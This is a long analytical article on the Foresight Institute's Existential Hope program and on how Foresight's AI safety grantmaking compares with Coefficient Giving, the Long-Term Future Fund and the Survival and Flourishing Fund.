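Greaves is less convinced by the examples of existing work on hope. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had suggested that people increase existential hope by trying to make the world robustly prepared for whatever obstacles come. She finds the connection "obscure", since preparing for unknown dangers looks like an indirect way to reduce risk. She also leaves open whether there are any plausible eucatastrophes that people can do much to bring about, which a program devoted to existential hope needs to answer.

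### What Foresight means by the term

The Existential Hope program defines the term for its newsletter readers as the belief that people can build a future where humanity "doesn't just survive, but flourishes". The 2015 paper used the term for a probability, which could be high or low regardless of what anyone believed. The program's examples are also more modest than the paper's example of the origin of life. They include removing carbon from the air, preventing diseases of old age and using AI to make better decisions. Any of these could help billions of people without greatly changing the expected value of the next million years.

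The looser meaning is more practical because a student can describe a good city in 2035 without estimating the value of everything that comes afterwards. However, the 2015 argument for seeking rare events of enormous value does not by itself support describing pleasant cities.

A different argument fits the program better. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues for improving the futures in which humanity survives, as well as for avoiding extinction. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, would achieve a tenth of the good it could. On average, it would achieve 8% of its potential. Raising the chance of survival to 90% would increase this to 9%, while doubling the quality of the future would increase it to 16%. These numbers are invented, and doubling the quality of the future may be much harder than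 making survival more likely. But the example shows why someone worried about extinction might also want to know what a good future would contain.

### Six scenarios from 2023

The program held its Existential Hope Day in San Francisco on 27 February 2023. Ord was one of the thirteen speakers, along with the economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Michael Nielsen. Duettmann and Erkers (2023) write in *Existential Hope Day 2023* that the day's main aim was to get a clearer idea of what positive futures might look like. The participants wrote six scenarios.

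"Good Singularity" is the most useful of these for judging the method, because it includes signs of progress. In this scenario, everybody receives a basic income, wildlife is safe, and education, banking, government and family life have improved. A "true truth system" keeps institutions open and accountable. Technology advances at the best possible speed and stays in line with human values. After ten years, there are fewer wars, Congress has higher approval ratings, activist groups form faster, and "windfall trusts" exist, presumably to share the profits from AI. After fifty years, the truth system is fully established and the world is peaceful, fair and prosperous.

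Some of these signs will be easy to check in 2033, such as the approval ratings of Congress. But the scenario includes very little about how to achieve what the participants wanted. It doesn't explain how the truth system would decide a disputed question or who would run it. It also assumes that AI follows human values, and getting AI to do so is the main problem that AI safety researchers are trying to solve.

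The other scenarios are similar in style. In "Multigenerational Habitat in Space", people live on Earth and in spaceships with fish ponds, and play sports in zero gravity. "Epistemic Revolution" is about AI that helps people learn faster and settle conflicts, and "AI-Enabled Personal Flourishing" is about AI that helps them live by their deeper values. "Flying Cows" has flying electric bicycles, and names climate change and corporate control of AI as obstacles people had to overcome. In the last scenario, AI mediates between communities that share a sense of meaning. One day was probably too short to turn these wishes into plans.

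### A hackathon and a course

A year later the program tried to produce more concrete plans. On 5 and 6 February 2024 it held a hackathon in San Francisco with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks and benefits of powerful technologies. Teams designed institutions to steer transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The winner was the Flourishing Foundation, which wants consumer products that use such AI to improve people's well-being. The foundation's central question, according to Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope* podcast, is "Can AI make us happier?" It planned to develop new norms and communities for the designers of these products. That could be valuable, but it has little bearing on the harder problems of governing AI, such as what to do if two countries are racing to build AGI.

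The program has also made a free online course in worldbuilding, the craft of inventing a society in enough detail that its parts fit together. Students describe the world in 2035 and work backwards to the steps that might lead there. The course takes about an hour and a half and has guest lectures by Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, and the data scientist Hannah Ritchie, among others. Announcing the course on the EA Forum, elte wrote that it was for newcomers, especially those without a technical background, and probably had little new to teach people who already knew about AI risk.

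In 2026 the program offered $10,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for the best entry, for imagined future worlds by people who had completed its *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course*. The course lists imagination, coherence, hopefulness and ambition "grounded in reality" among the criteria. An earlier contest for worlds set in 2045 was won by "Cities of Orare", in which AI-powered prediction markets help people pool what they know.

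### Podcast, fellows and memes

Allison Duettmann and Beatrice Erkers host the podcast and ask experts what a good future looks like and how the experts' work could contribute to it. Guests have included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who talked about AI that is uncertain of what people want, and Audrey Tang, who described how ordinary citizens dealt with a wave of AI deepfakes. These conversations tend to be more concrete than the 2023 scenarios because guests can talk about things they have already tried.

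The institute says it supports seven Existential Hope fellows a year as part of its wider fellowship. The fellows it names include Fin Moorhouse, who worked with MacAskill on *Better Futures*.

The program's most disputed project is its prize for a meme, an image, short video or phrase that people copy and pass on. In *Launching the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize*, elte (2025) argued that most well-known images of the future are grim, including the novel *1984* and the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that destroys the world to make paperclips. The program wanted hopeful ideas that people would remember as easily.

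Some readers of the announcement thought the prize was far too large. One suggested spending $100 on the meme and the rest on saving children or animals, and others feared bad publicity. A defender answered that popularising ideas has sometimes brought very high returns, and that public relations firms charge more. Another reader doubted that any contest had more than a 5% chance of producing something nearly as powerful as *1984*. On that estimate, the program would spend an average of at least $200,000 in prizes per success. This would be cheap for an idea that shaped public debate for decades. But a hopeful meme could spread widely without changing anyone's decisions, so the number of people who share it would be a poor measure of success.

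The program is running the contest again, with a deadline of 1 November 2026. Existential Hope will judge entries partly on "optimism & accuracy", which it treats as a single criterion, though the two can easily conflict. An entrant who predicts in a video that all infectious disease will end by 2035 would be more optimistic than one who predicts cleaner air in schools, but much less likely to be right.

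### AI Pathways

The program's most substantial work is AI Pathways, a pair of scenarios for 2035 that it published in August 2025. Erkers and Linda Petrini wrote them after interviewing experts, and revised them after several rounds of comments. According to the Foresight Institute, they chose futures that people often mention but seldom describe in practical detail.

In the Tool AI scenario, companies build powerful, controllable systems with little ability to pursue goals on their own. Many of these systems are narrow, so one might design drugs extremely well but be unable to run the company that sells them. The premise is that such tools could provide many of the benefits people hope to get from AGI, such as new medicines and faster science, without the risk of building it.

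The Tool AI scenario also assumes that companies will hold back from building more independent systems, which is harder to defend. Suppose a tool saves an office $50,000 a year but still needs an employee who earns $60,000 to direct it. An AI agent that did the whole job would save $110,000, before the cost of the AI itself. Companies would have a strong incentive to sell the agent, so keeping to Tool AI would probably require laws, liability rules or an agreement among developers. The institute asked Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute to test the scenario on a podcast, including its incentives and its treatment of liability.

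The other scenario follows d/acc, the strategy of speeding up defensive and decentralised technologies. Groups coordinate from the bottom up and build privacy and resilience into their systems from the start. This assumes that many independent groups can pay for protection that benefits everyone, even though each has a reason to let the others pay. For example, a town that fits its schools with better air filters also protects neighbouring towns that spent nothing. The scenario also assumes that defensive technology will improve at least as fast as the means of attack.

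The project names thirteen contributors to each scenario and warns that they do not necessarily endorse the result. Those for Tool AI include Cotton-Barratt, the economist Anton Korinek and researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Those for d/acc include Vitalik Buterin, who invented the term, and two of Foresight's own leaders, Duettmann and Christine Peterson. Another contributor to d/acc works at Protocol Labs, which helps fund the institute's grants. People who build decentralised technology know its practical problems, so they were good advisors on the details, but the project would have needed more sceptics to find out whether the whole strategy could fail.

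Unlike most hopeful scenarios, the two in AI Pathways can be checked against events. Metaculus turned milestones from both into public questions, which stay open until 2030, so readers will be able to see whether events diverge from the scenarios. The Foresight Institute also offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the most insightful comments on these questions. The institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* invited readers to criticise the scenarios and called them "not predictions or endorsements".

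### The Future of Life Institute's grant

On 17 July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a recommended grant of $485,000 to expand the program, more than the $440,000 the Foresight Institute divided among its first ten AI safety projects. The grant's stated purpose is to create "compelling, actionable visions" that can guide the development of beneficial technology, with more participation from around the world.

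The two organisations already knew each other well. The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* describes the hackathon, the worldbuilding course and AI Pathways as parts of the funder's own effort to encourage hopeful stories, which also included worldbuilding and screenwriting competitions in 2022. Future of Life Institute staff contributed to both AI Pathways scenarios. The funder therefore had unusually good information about the program, but it was not an outside judge of work it had helped to make.

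The program's purpose includes two promises that someone could check, which are to make participation more global and to produce actionable visions. The program could show progress on the first by publishing the countries of its students and prize entrants each year. To show that its visions were actionable, it would need examples of people who had acted on them, such as a research group that started a project because of a gap it noticed in the AI Pathways scenarios. The institute already suggests that researchers and funders use the scenarios this way.

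### Who takes part?

In May 2026, Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope* newsletter had over 17,000 subscribers, some of whom had not signed up for it. When the program started the newsletter in its present form, it added subscribers to the institute's general newsletter, as it told them in *Why most scientists aren’t solving the world’s biggest problems*.

Visible activity is much lower than the subscriber count. Existential Hope's *Archive* shows between 2 and 38 reactions to each of the twelve posts from April to mid-June 2026, and half of the posts had six or fewer. Most newsletter readers never react to a post, so the true readership must be far larger than these figures. Still, the number of subscribers is weak evidence of how many people the program has influenced.

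The course gallery gives a better idea of active participation. In 2026 it had ten pages, with eight worlds on the first, so it held at most about eighty worlds, including at least one test entry. Some people probably worked in teams, and others may have finished the course without submitting anything. If the 26 contributors to AI Pathways, the fellows and the podcast guests are included, a reasonable guess is that a few hundred people have made or helped make something for the program. The program has not published figures for course enrolment, podcast listeners or entries to the meme prize.

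The small number of participants would be less of a problem if they were influential. Some contributors to AI Pathways are influential, but they had well-developed views about the future long before Foresight interviewed them. The program would have changed more minds if it had reached young officials or engineers who were still forming their views.

### Can people build what they have not imagined?

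The Foresight Institute's announcement of the hackathon gave the program's reasoning as "we cannot create what we cannot imagine". Read literally, this is false. Greaves mentions the industrial revolution as a possible eucatastrophe, but nobody designed it as a whole. Inventors wanted better pumps and cheaper cloth, and did not foresee the larger result. The origin of life, the leading example in the 2015 paper, happened before anyone existed to imagine it.

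A weaker version of the claim is more believable. The Foresight Institute's *Announcing the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize* argues that people consider fewer options if all the familiar images are dystopian. A shared picture can also help strangers coordinate. For example, engineers, investors and city officials are more likely to build compatible charging stations if they all expect streets full of electric cars.

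Frightening pictures of the future can be useful too. *1984* gave people a quick way to explain what was wrong with mass surveillance, and it may have helped them oppose it. Imagining something is also not enough to create it. The molecular factories described in *Engines of Creation* have not been built.

Psychologists have studied whether positive visions make people try harder, although not in connection with this program. In one of a set of studies published in 2002, Gabriele Oettingen and Doris Mayer followed German graduates who were looking for work. Those who expected to succeed did better than others, but those who often had pleasant fantasies about success sent out fewer applications, received fewer offers and later earned less. The researchers suggested that enjoying imagined success can make people less willing to work for it.

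Research on whole societies is more encouraging. In 2018 Julian Fernando and colleagues reported that people who had thought about an ideal society expressed stronger intentions to criticise and change their own. The effect seemed to come from comparing the ideal with the present. However, the researchers measured intentions, which often differ from what people do.

These findings suggest that a hopeful scenario describing only the happy result could make readers complacent, while one that also describes the obstacles might encourage them to act. Existential Hope's *Worldbuilding Course Worksheet* takes the second approach. It asks students to describe a major crisis that their world overcame, and then to name a part of their account that might be too easy. The 2023 scenarios mostly lack this kind of detail, and memes are too short to include it.

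Existential Hope responds to the charge of wishful thinking by saying that good outcomes "aren't guaranteed" and depend on what people choose to study and work on. This is a sensible position, but the contests reward only hopeful futures, so entrants have little reason to say how likely theirs are. A student looking through the whole gallery would see dozens of ways for AI to go well and might conclude that it probably will. The Future of Life Institute avoids this problem in Tomorrow's AI, a website with thirteen scenarios that include both good and bad outcomes.

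### Whose good future?

Hopeful scenarios also reflect the tastes of the people who write them. Two of the six from 2023 mention solarpunk, a style of art and fiction that combines green technology with nature and local communities. Two include terraforming, which means making other planets fit to live on. Of the seven genuine worlds on the first page of the course gallery, three feature decentralised energy or the end of centralised technology companies. These ideas are popular among people around Foresight. Someone who hoped for strong national governments, or for a more religious society with less technology, would find little in the scenarios that matched those hopes.

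A more serious problem is that a pleasant description can hide a conflict over values. The 2023 scenario about AI and communities of meaning describes a "Pareto-optimal utopia where everyone benefits". Economists call an outcome Pareto-optimal if nobody can gain without somebody else losing, which does not mean that everyone benefits. A world where one person owned everything could be Pareto-optimal, because any gift to the poor would leave the owner with less.

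The 2015 definitions do not settle such conflicts either, because Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" to mean whatever people care about. Suppose space settlement would increase the population from 10 billion to 30 billion but reduce each person's well-being from 10 points to 8. Total well-being would rise from 100 billion points to 240 billion, so someone who cares about the total might call this a eucatastrophe, while someone who cares about average well-being would see a fall of a fifth. Better forecasting could not resolve their disagreement, because they agree on what would happen.

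The program has given some airtime to people who take these problems seriously. The philosopher SJ Beard, who wrote the book *Existential Hope*, appeared on its podcast in the episode *Can you build a great future by just being a good person?* Beard thinks it may be dangerous to aim for a final, perfect world, and would prefer each generation to make things a little better and the next a little wiser. This leaves later generations free to correct mistakes, including mistakes about what is worth wanting. AI Pathways fits this advice fairly well, since it presents two futures for comparison without recommending either.

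Another guest, Taylor Dee Hawkins, campaigns for long-term policy in Australia. Existential Hope's *Political polarization has an unexpected solution* presents her view that people agree more about the future than about the present, and reports that her organisation won support from rival parties in a divided parliament. People may agree partly because the future is vague. Nearly everyone wants their grandchildren to have clean energy, but many would object to a power line next to their own house. Worldbuilders could bring out these disagreements if the worksheet also included questions about who would lose something in their world and why those people should accept it.

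## How does its approach to safety differ from that of effective-altruist funders?

The Foresight Institute is much smaller than the main effective-altruist funders of AI safety, asks for little work on government policy, and supports sciences that most of them do not fund. But it fears many of the same dangers and has funded several of the same organisations. In autumn 2026 it also offered to refer its applicants to a funding platform that some of those funders' donors support.

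### Four funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and made small grants, often to individuals. It closed in August 2026, and EA Funds, the centre's grantmaking arm, opened the Transformative AI Fund in its place.

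The Survival and Flourishing Fund falls between these funders and Foresight. Its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. The fund supports many organisations in the effective altruism network, but it also has programs on freedom and human enhancement that would fit well at Foresight.

The table draws on the funders' funding calls, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, and Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest last updated on 1 November.

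| | Foresight | Coefficient Giving | Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money per year | About $3 million announced for 2026 | $409 million in 2025; about $1 billion planned for catastrophic risks in 2026 | $1.2 million in 2025; about $4 million expected in 2026 | $34 million recommended in 2025; $63 million in the main 2026 round |
| Typical grant | $30,000–100,000 | $200,000–2 million a year for a first grant in AI governance | $10,000–150,000 | Median of about $240,000 in 2025 |
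| Areas | Local computing; coordination; AI-driven biology, brain science and nanotechnology | Technical safety, governance, security, training people | Technical safety and governance, with some forecasting and training | Mostly AI risk; also freedom, fairness and human enhancement |
| How it chooses | Staff screen proposals, then technical advisors assess them | Staff find most projects themselves and investigate them | Anyone can apply at any time; small team decides | Part-time evaluators rate applications and software combines the ratings |
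| Open source | Required | No requirement in its AI governance call | No requirement announced | Possible condition for companies outside four countries |
| Policy | No call of its own; smaller grants for AI insurance and open governance | A separate AI governance call, which closed in January 2026 | One of its main areas | Roughly a quarter of the 2025 total |

Manifund warns that Coefficient's public database leaves out some very large grants, including one of $160 million in 2026. These omissions hardly affect a comparison with Foresight, because Coefficient is so much larger. If Coefficient gives away $1 billion in a year, it gives away the equivalent of Foresight's announced annual budget about every 26 hours.

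Foresight and Coefficient Giving do not compete for most applicants. Coefficient Giving says in its *Request for Proposals: AI Governance* that it prefers other funders to pay for projects that need less than $200,000 a year. A researcher who needs $60,000 for a year's work is therefore better off applying to Foresight. But other funders have started to make small grants too. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people in AI safety, had made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million by November 2026, nearly all of them that year.

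Foresight has also lost the speed advantage it had in 2023, when it took applications at any time. It now takes about three months after a deadline to decide. BlueDot takes an average of five days to decide on grants of up to $20,000 and about four weeks for grants of up to $200,000. The Transformative AI Fund aims for six to eight weeks, though it warns of delays. Only the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main rounds are clearly slower, at six to eight months, and that fund makes smaller grants in the meantime.

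The funders differ most on policy. By a rough count, fourteen organisations that work mainly on AI policy or governance were due about $9 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. The AI Policy Institute alone was due $1.6 million, more than all the grants Foresight paid in 2024.

### Concentrated power

In its October 2026 call, the Foresight Institute lists the centralisation of computing, talent and decisions as a danger alongside "civilization-destroying capabilities", without ranking them. In its governance call, Coefficient gives two examples of how AI could cause a catastrophe: malicious people might misuse it, or humanity might lose control of systems that act on their own. A president who used obedient AI systems to abolish elections would arguably be misusing them, but Coefficient does not single out such cases.

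Foresight's approach differs much less from that of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund says its Freedom Track, a group of three evaluators, looks for ways to avoid "concentrations of authority" in governments, companies or elsewhere. Another group looks for ways AI could help people who have little power. In the main round of 2026, the Freedom Track recommended $31.2 million in grants, about ten times Foresight's announced budget for the year.

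Much of that money probably went to other causes, because evaluators may support any application. In 2025 the Freedom Track recommended $14 million, but applications aimed only at freedom received $1.1 million from all the evaluators combined, and those aimed at both freedom and fairness received another $10.7 million. Even so, Foresight is not the only funder that worries about who will control AI.

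Foresight differs more in what it wants to do about the problem. Shapira (2026), an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, lists Tallinn's priorities, which include certificates for large data centres, speed limits on training, committees that can veto a model's release, and global off-switches. All of these need an authority strong enough to enforce them, whereas Foresight wants to give people computers of their own.

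These remedies can conflict. Inspectors could visit fifty large data centres but not fifty thousand homes, so a global off-switch would be much harder to build in the world Foresight wants. Limits on training would be less affected, since home clusters are too small to train leading models. In Foresight's view, a body able to turn off every AI system would itself be a dangerous concentration of power.

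### Slowing AI down

Foresight has preferred protective technology to restraint ever since Drexler argued that nobody could slow progress. In September 2026, several leaders of AI companies said that AI development should slow. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to "pace" their work. He meant that they should take enough time to make models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it, without stopping training, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him.

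Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that AI research should pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Amodei had written the day before that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable.

It is unclear whether Foresight or its leaders took a position in this debate. In its October call, the institute neither supports nor opposes slowing AI. It favours projects that can produce results within one to three years, which suggests that it expects a fast transition, though it might still prefer a slower one.

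Slowing AI and building protective technology also support each other. Amodei argued that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if people used the time to make AI safer. A delay helps much less if nobody has useful work to do during it, and Foresight funds some of that work. Its slowest projects, such as brain emulation, would gain the most from a delay.

Not all effective-altruist funders want to slow AI either. Coefficient's governance call includes "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to take certain precautions if its models become dangerous enough, so they would slow the company down only in some circumstances. Tallinn goes further with his speed limits and off-switches, but he also supports what Shapira calls constructive efforts, which aim to make advanced AI go well if it arrives. In the same 2025 round, his fund recommended $1.6 million for the Machine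 Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, and $175,000 for Foresight.

There are practical reasons to stay out of policy. Caleb Parikh, the outgoing head of the Long-Term Future Fund, explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that some of the grants he liked best, including grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy, created legal and reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Over time he began avoiding such grants, which was one reason he and his colleagues left. Coefficient invests in AI companies that its policy work could affect. By default it now donates its shares in those companies to a malaria charity, so it has no financial interest in the outcome.

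Protective technology often needs a rule before anyone will use it. A company can refuse to be inspected with OpenMined's software, for example. Coefficient could pay one group to build such a tool and another to work out a law requiring its use. Foresight mostly pays for the tool and has to hope that companies, insurers or other funders will get it adopted.

### Speculative science

Foresight funds stranger subjects than Coefficient or the Transformative AI Fund. Its autumn call covers reversible biostasis, replacement organs and automated nanotechnology. Open Philanthropy (2025) listed 21 research areas in its own technical call and marked its favourites, which included the study of jailbreaks (requests worded to make a model break its rules).

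Effective-altruist funders are willing to back projects that may fail. In its announcement of the Transformative AI Fund, EA Funds predicts that most of the fund's grants will achieve little or nothing, but that an occasional great success will make up for them. An unknown applicant with an unusual idea for detecting deceptive models would suit the fund well. Beginners may have a better chance there than at Foresight, which gives priority to teams with proven expertise.

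Foresight is more unusual in funding projects, such as work on freezing organs, that could fully succeed without making AI any safer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is again the exception among the other three funders. In 2026 it planned to give $2–4 million for work on human self-enhancement, arguing that people who improve their own intelligence may be able to keep pace with AI. Foresight makes a similar argument for brain-computer interfaces. The fund's 2025 round also included $667,000 for a biotechnology company, Ovelle Bio, and $220,000 for the Vitalism Charity Project, which wants to defeat ageing. Both sums are far above Foresight's usual maximum.

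Foresight's rule on publishing results may matter more than its choice of subjects. Foresight requires grantees to release their code, data and other outputs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mentions open source only as a possible condition for companies outside the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, because it needs extra assurance that those companies will spend charitable money properly. Coefficient instead expects applicants to identify the main ways their project could fail or do harm.

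Foresight's criteria for the autumn call do not mention possible harm, so a team whose protein-design software could also design a toxin would have to address that risk only if an advisor raised it. The same team would have to address it when applying to Coefficient.

### Shared grantees

Foresight's past grantees include four organisations that effective altruists know well: the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, MATS and PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. All four were also in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. The Center for AI Safety and MATS were each due $289,000, FAR AI $919,000 and PIBBSS about $1 million, though most of the money for FAR AI and PIBBSS depended on their raising matching gifts. Together the four were due $2.5 million, nearly as much as Foresight's whole announced budget for 2026.

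This overlap suggests that Foresight's advisors and effective-altruist evaluators often agree about who does good work. It is also slightly awkward for Foresight, which looks for neglected areas, because these organisations can raise money elsewhere. A small grant may still pay for something other donors would not have chosen to fund.

The institute has long wanted closer ties to effective altruism. On the EA Forum, it invited people to an Existential Hope event alongside an effective altruism conference, with talks by Toby Ord and Robin Hanson. It wrote that scientists and engineers had not yet taken up the movement's ideas, despite their potential to bring about "differential technological progress". This means developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, which is much the same idea as d/acc. The institute hoped effective altruists would bring their ideas to its workshops and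 learn some science in return.

The Foresight Institute has continued to seek applicants and audiences where effective altruists gather. It announced its first AI safety grants on LessWrong and its worldbuilding course on the EA Forum. At EAGxVirtual, an online effective altruism conference in 2024, Beatrice Erkers presented hopeful visions of the future as a complement to reducing existential risk.

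Foresight's most practical connection to these funders is that it shares applications with Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026. The platform's first donors included Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, and it expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round. An applicant who first hears of AI safety funding through Foresight could therefore receive money from some of effective altruism's largest donors if the platform's evaluators like the idea. Those evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who rejects Foresight's multipolar approach.

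### Is Foresight techno-optimist?

Foresight also works closely with people who use the label d/acc. In November 2024, Allison Duettmann and Lisa Thiergart hosted a Foresight salon in San Francisco on AI security and defensive acceleration. According to Foresight, the speakers were Parikh of the Long-Term Future Fund, Adam Gleave of FAR AI, Sella Nevo of RAND and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research. The following week Niamh Peren, then Foresight's head of innovation and strategy, spoke about brain emulation at d/acc Discovery Day in Bangkok, part of a conference for Ethereum developers.

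The salon shows that d/acc is hard to separate from effective altruism in practice. Parikh ran an effective-altruist fund, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round included about $3.1 million for FAR AI, Palisade and a policy centre at RAND. Foresight contributed by introducing this work to people who see themselves as builders and might avoid a meeting about regulation.

"Techno-optimist" describes the institute fairly well in the sense Vitalik Buterin used in his essay on d/acc, but poorly in the sense popularized by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) treats existential risk as one of the ideas that hold technology back, while Foresight judges applications partly by how much they reduce that risk. The institute seems hopeful about what technology can do and doubtful that anyone with the power to stop it could be trusted.

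### What outsiders think of Foresight

The most informative outside judgment comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because its method quantifies each evaluator's opinion. Evaluators enter how valuable successive amounts of money would be to each applicant. For example, an evaluator might think that the first $50,000 for a laboratory would do more good than anything else on the list, but that a second $50,000 would do very little. Software then works out how each evaluator would spend different budgets, and Tallinn decides how much to rely on each of them. One evaluator with a strong opinion can be enough for a project to get funded, even without majority support.

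The three evaluators on the Freedom Track accounted for $142,000 of Foresight's $175,000. The six on the Main Track accounted for the other $33,000, and the three on the Fairness Track recommended nothing. The fund also calculates what an imaginary evaluator with everyone's average opinions would recommend, which produced a recommendation of $676,000 for FAR AI and nothing for Foresight. So a few evaluators liked Foresight, but the group as a whole preferred to spend the money elsewhere. The recommendation was for general support, so it reflects opinions of the institute rather than of its AI grants.

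The evaluators also had little time. Zvi (2025), one of the Freedom Track's three evaluators, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he worked well beyond the required hours but still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application, so he had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. The grant is therefore weak evidence of Foresight's quality, and its small size is weak evidence against it.

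Other opinions are even less informative. Manifund leaves Foresight out of its main table of funders and describes the autumn call in a supplementary list, without praising or criticising it. The Future of Life Institute supported Existential Hope but had helped to make some of the program's work. No independent evaluation of Foresight's AI grants appears to be public. In 2023, an organisation that advises donors evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* explains that the organisation then relied on the fund for its recommendations but has not yet evaluated the new fund.

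### Many small bets or fewer large ones

The best argument for Foresight's approach is that nobody knows which neglected ideas will work. It can fund thirty projects at $100,000 each for about $3 million. If each has a 3% chance of finding something that deserves much more money, there is a 60% chance that at least one will. Coefficient might spend the same amount on two or three organisations whose value is already fairly clear.

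The discovery helps only if somebody notices it and pays for the next stage. Foresight usually cannot pay for that stage itself, and it publishes too little about its results for other funders to tell which of the thirty deserves more. Sharing applications with Lightcone Commons helps people find money to start a project, but not to continue one that has succeeded.

Large funders can support a good project for as long as it needs. Coefficient often starts with a moderate grant and renews it, sometimes at a larger size, once the project shows success. It has given Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, more than $70 million over two years. A series of $100,000 grants could not build an organisation of that size. Coefficient's applicants also face more questions. In the governance call, those who passed a short first stage spent two to six hours on a full proposal,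 then worked with the staff member investigating the grant.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a big budget, but the head of the company that runs its rounds admitted that the 2026 process caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. Some projects that evaluators had recommended did not get their money through the fund.

The more serious weakness is that a small number of people make most of the decisions. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The funders also share donors. Moskovitz, who provides much of Coefficient's money, is providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $63 million main round in 2026 and planned to put about $5 million into the first Lightcone Commons round.

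Independent judgment among funders matters most for unusual ideas. If a good but strange proposal has a one-in-three chance of persuading any given funder, and six funders judge it independently, it has a 91% chance of persuading at least one. If all six rely on the same few advisors, its chance stays close to one in three. Foresight gets most of its money from other donors, many of them in the blockchain industry, and takes advice from scientists outside the usual AI safety circles. Its judgment is therefore probably more independent than that of another fund with the same donors as existing ones.

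Parikh's account of the Long-Term Future Fund partly supports this. He argues that full-time grantmakers rarely know any one field deeply, so they find it hard to feel confident about overlooked or unfashionable ideas. His fund therefore relied on people who spent most of their time doing research or running organisations. Foresight's technical advisors play a similar role.

Small, independent funders may soon become more useful. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that fortunes made in AI could add $37–100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, much of it at first for making the arrival of advanced AI go well. If she is even roughly right, good projects will be harder to find than money. Coefficient has already closed its governance call so that its staff can spend more time looking for gaps. EA Funds instead hopes that open applications will turn up projects nobody thought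 to ask for. Foresight shares that hope, but it now competes for the same applicants with funders that answer faster and do not ask them to spend time in Berlin or San Francisco.
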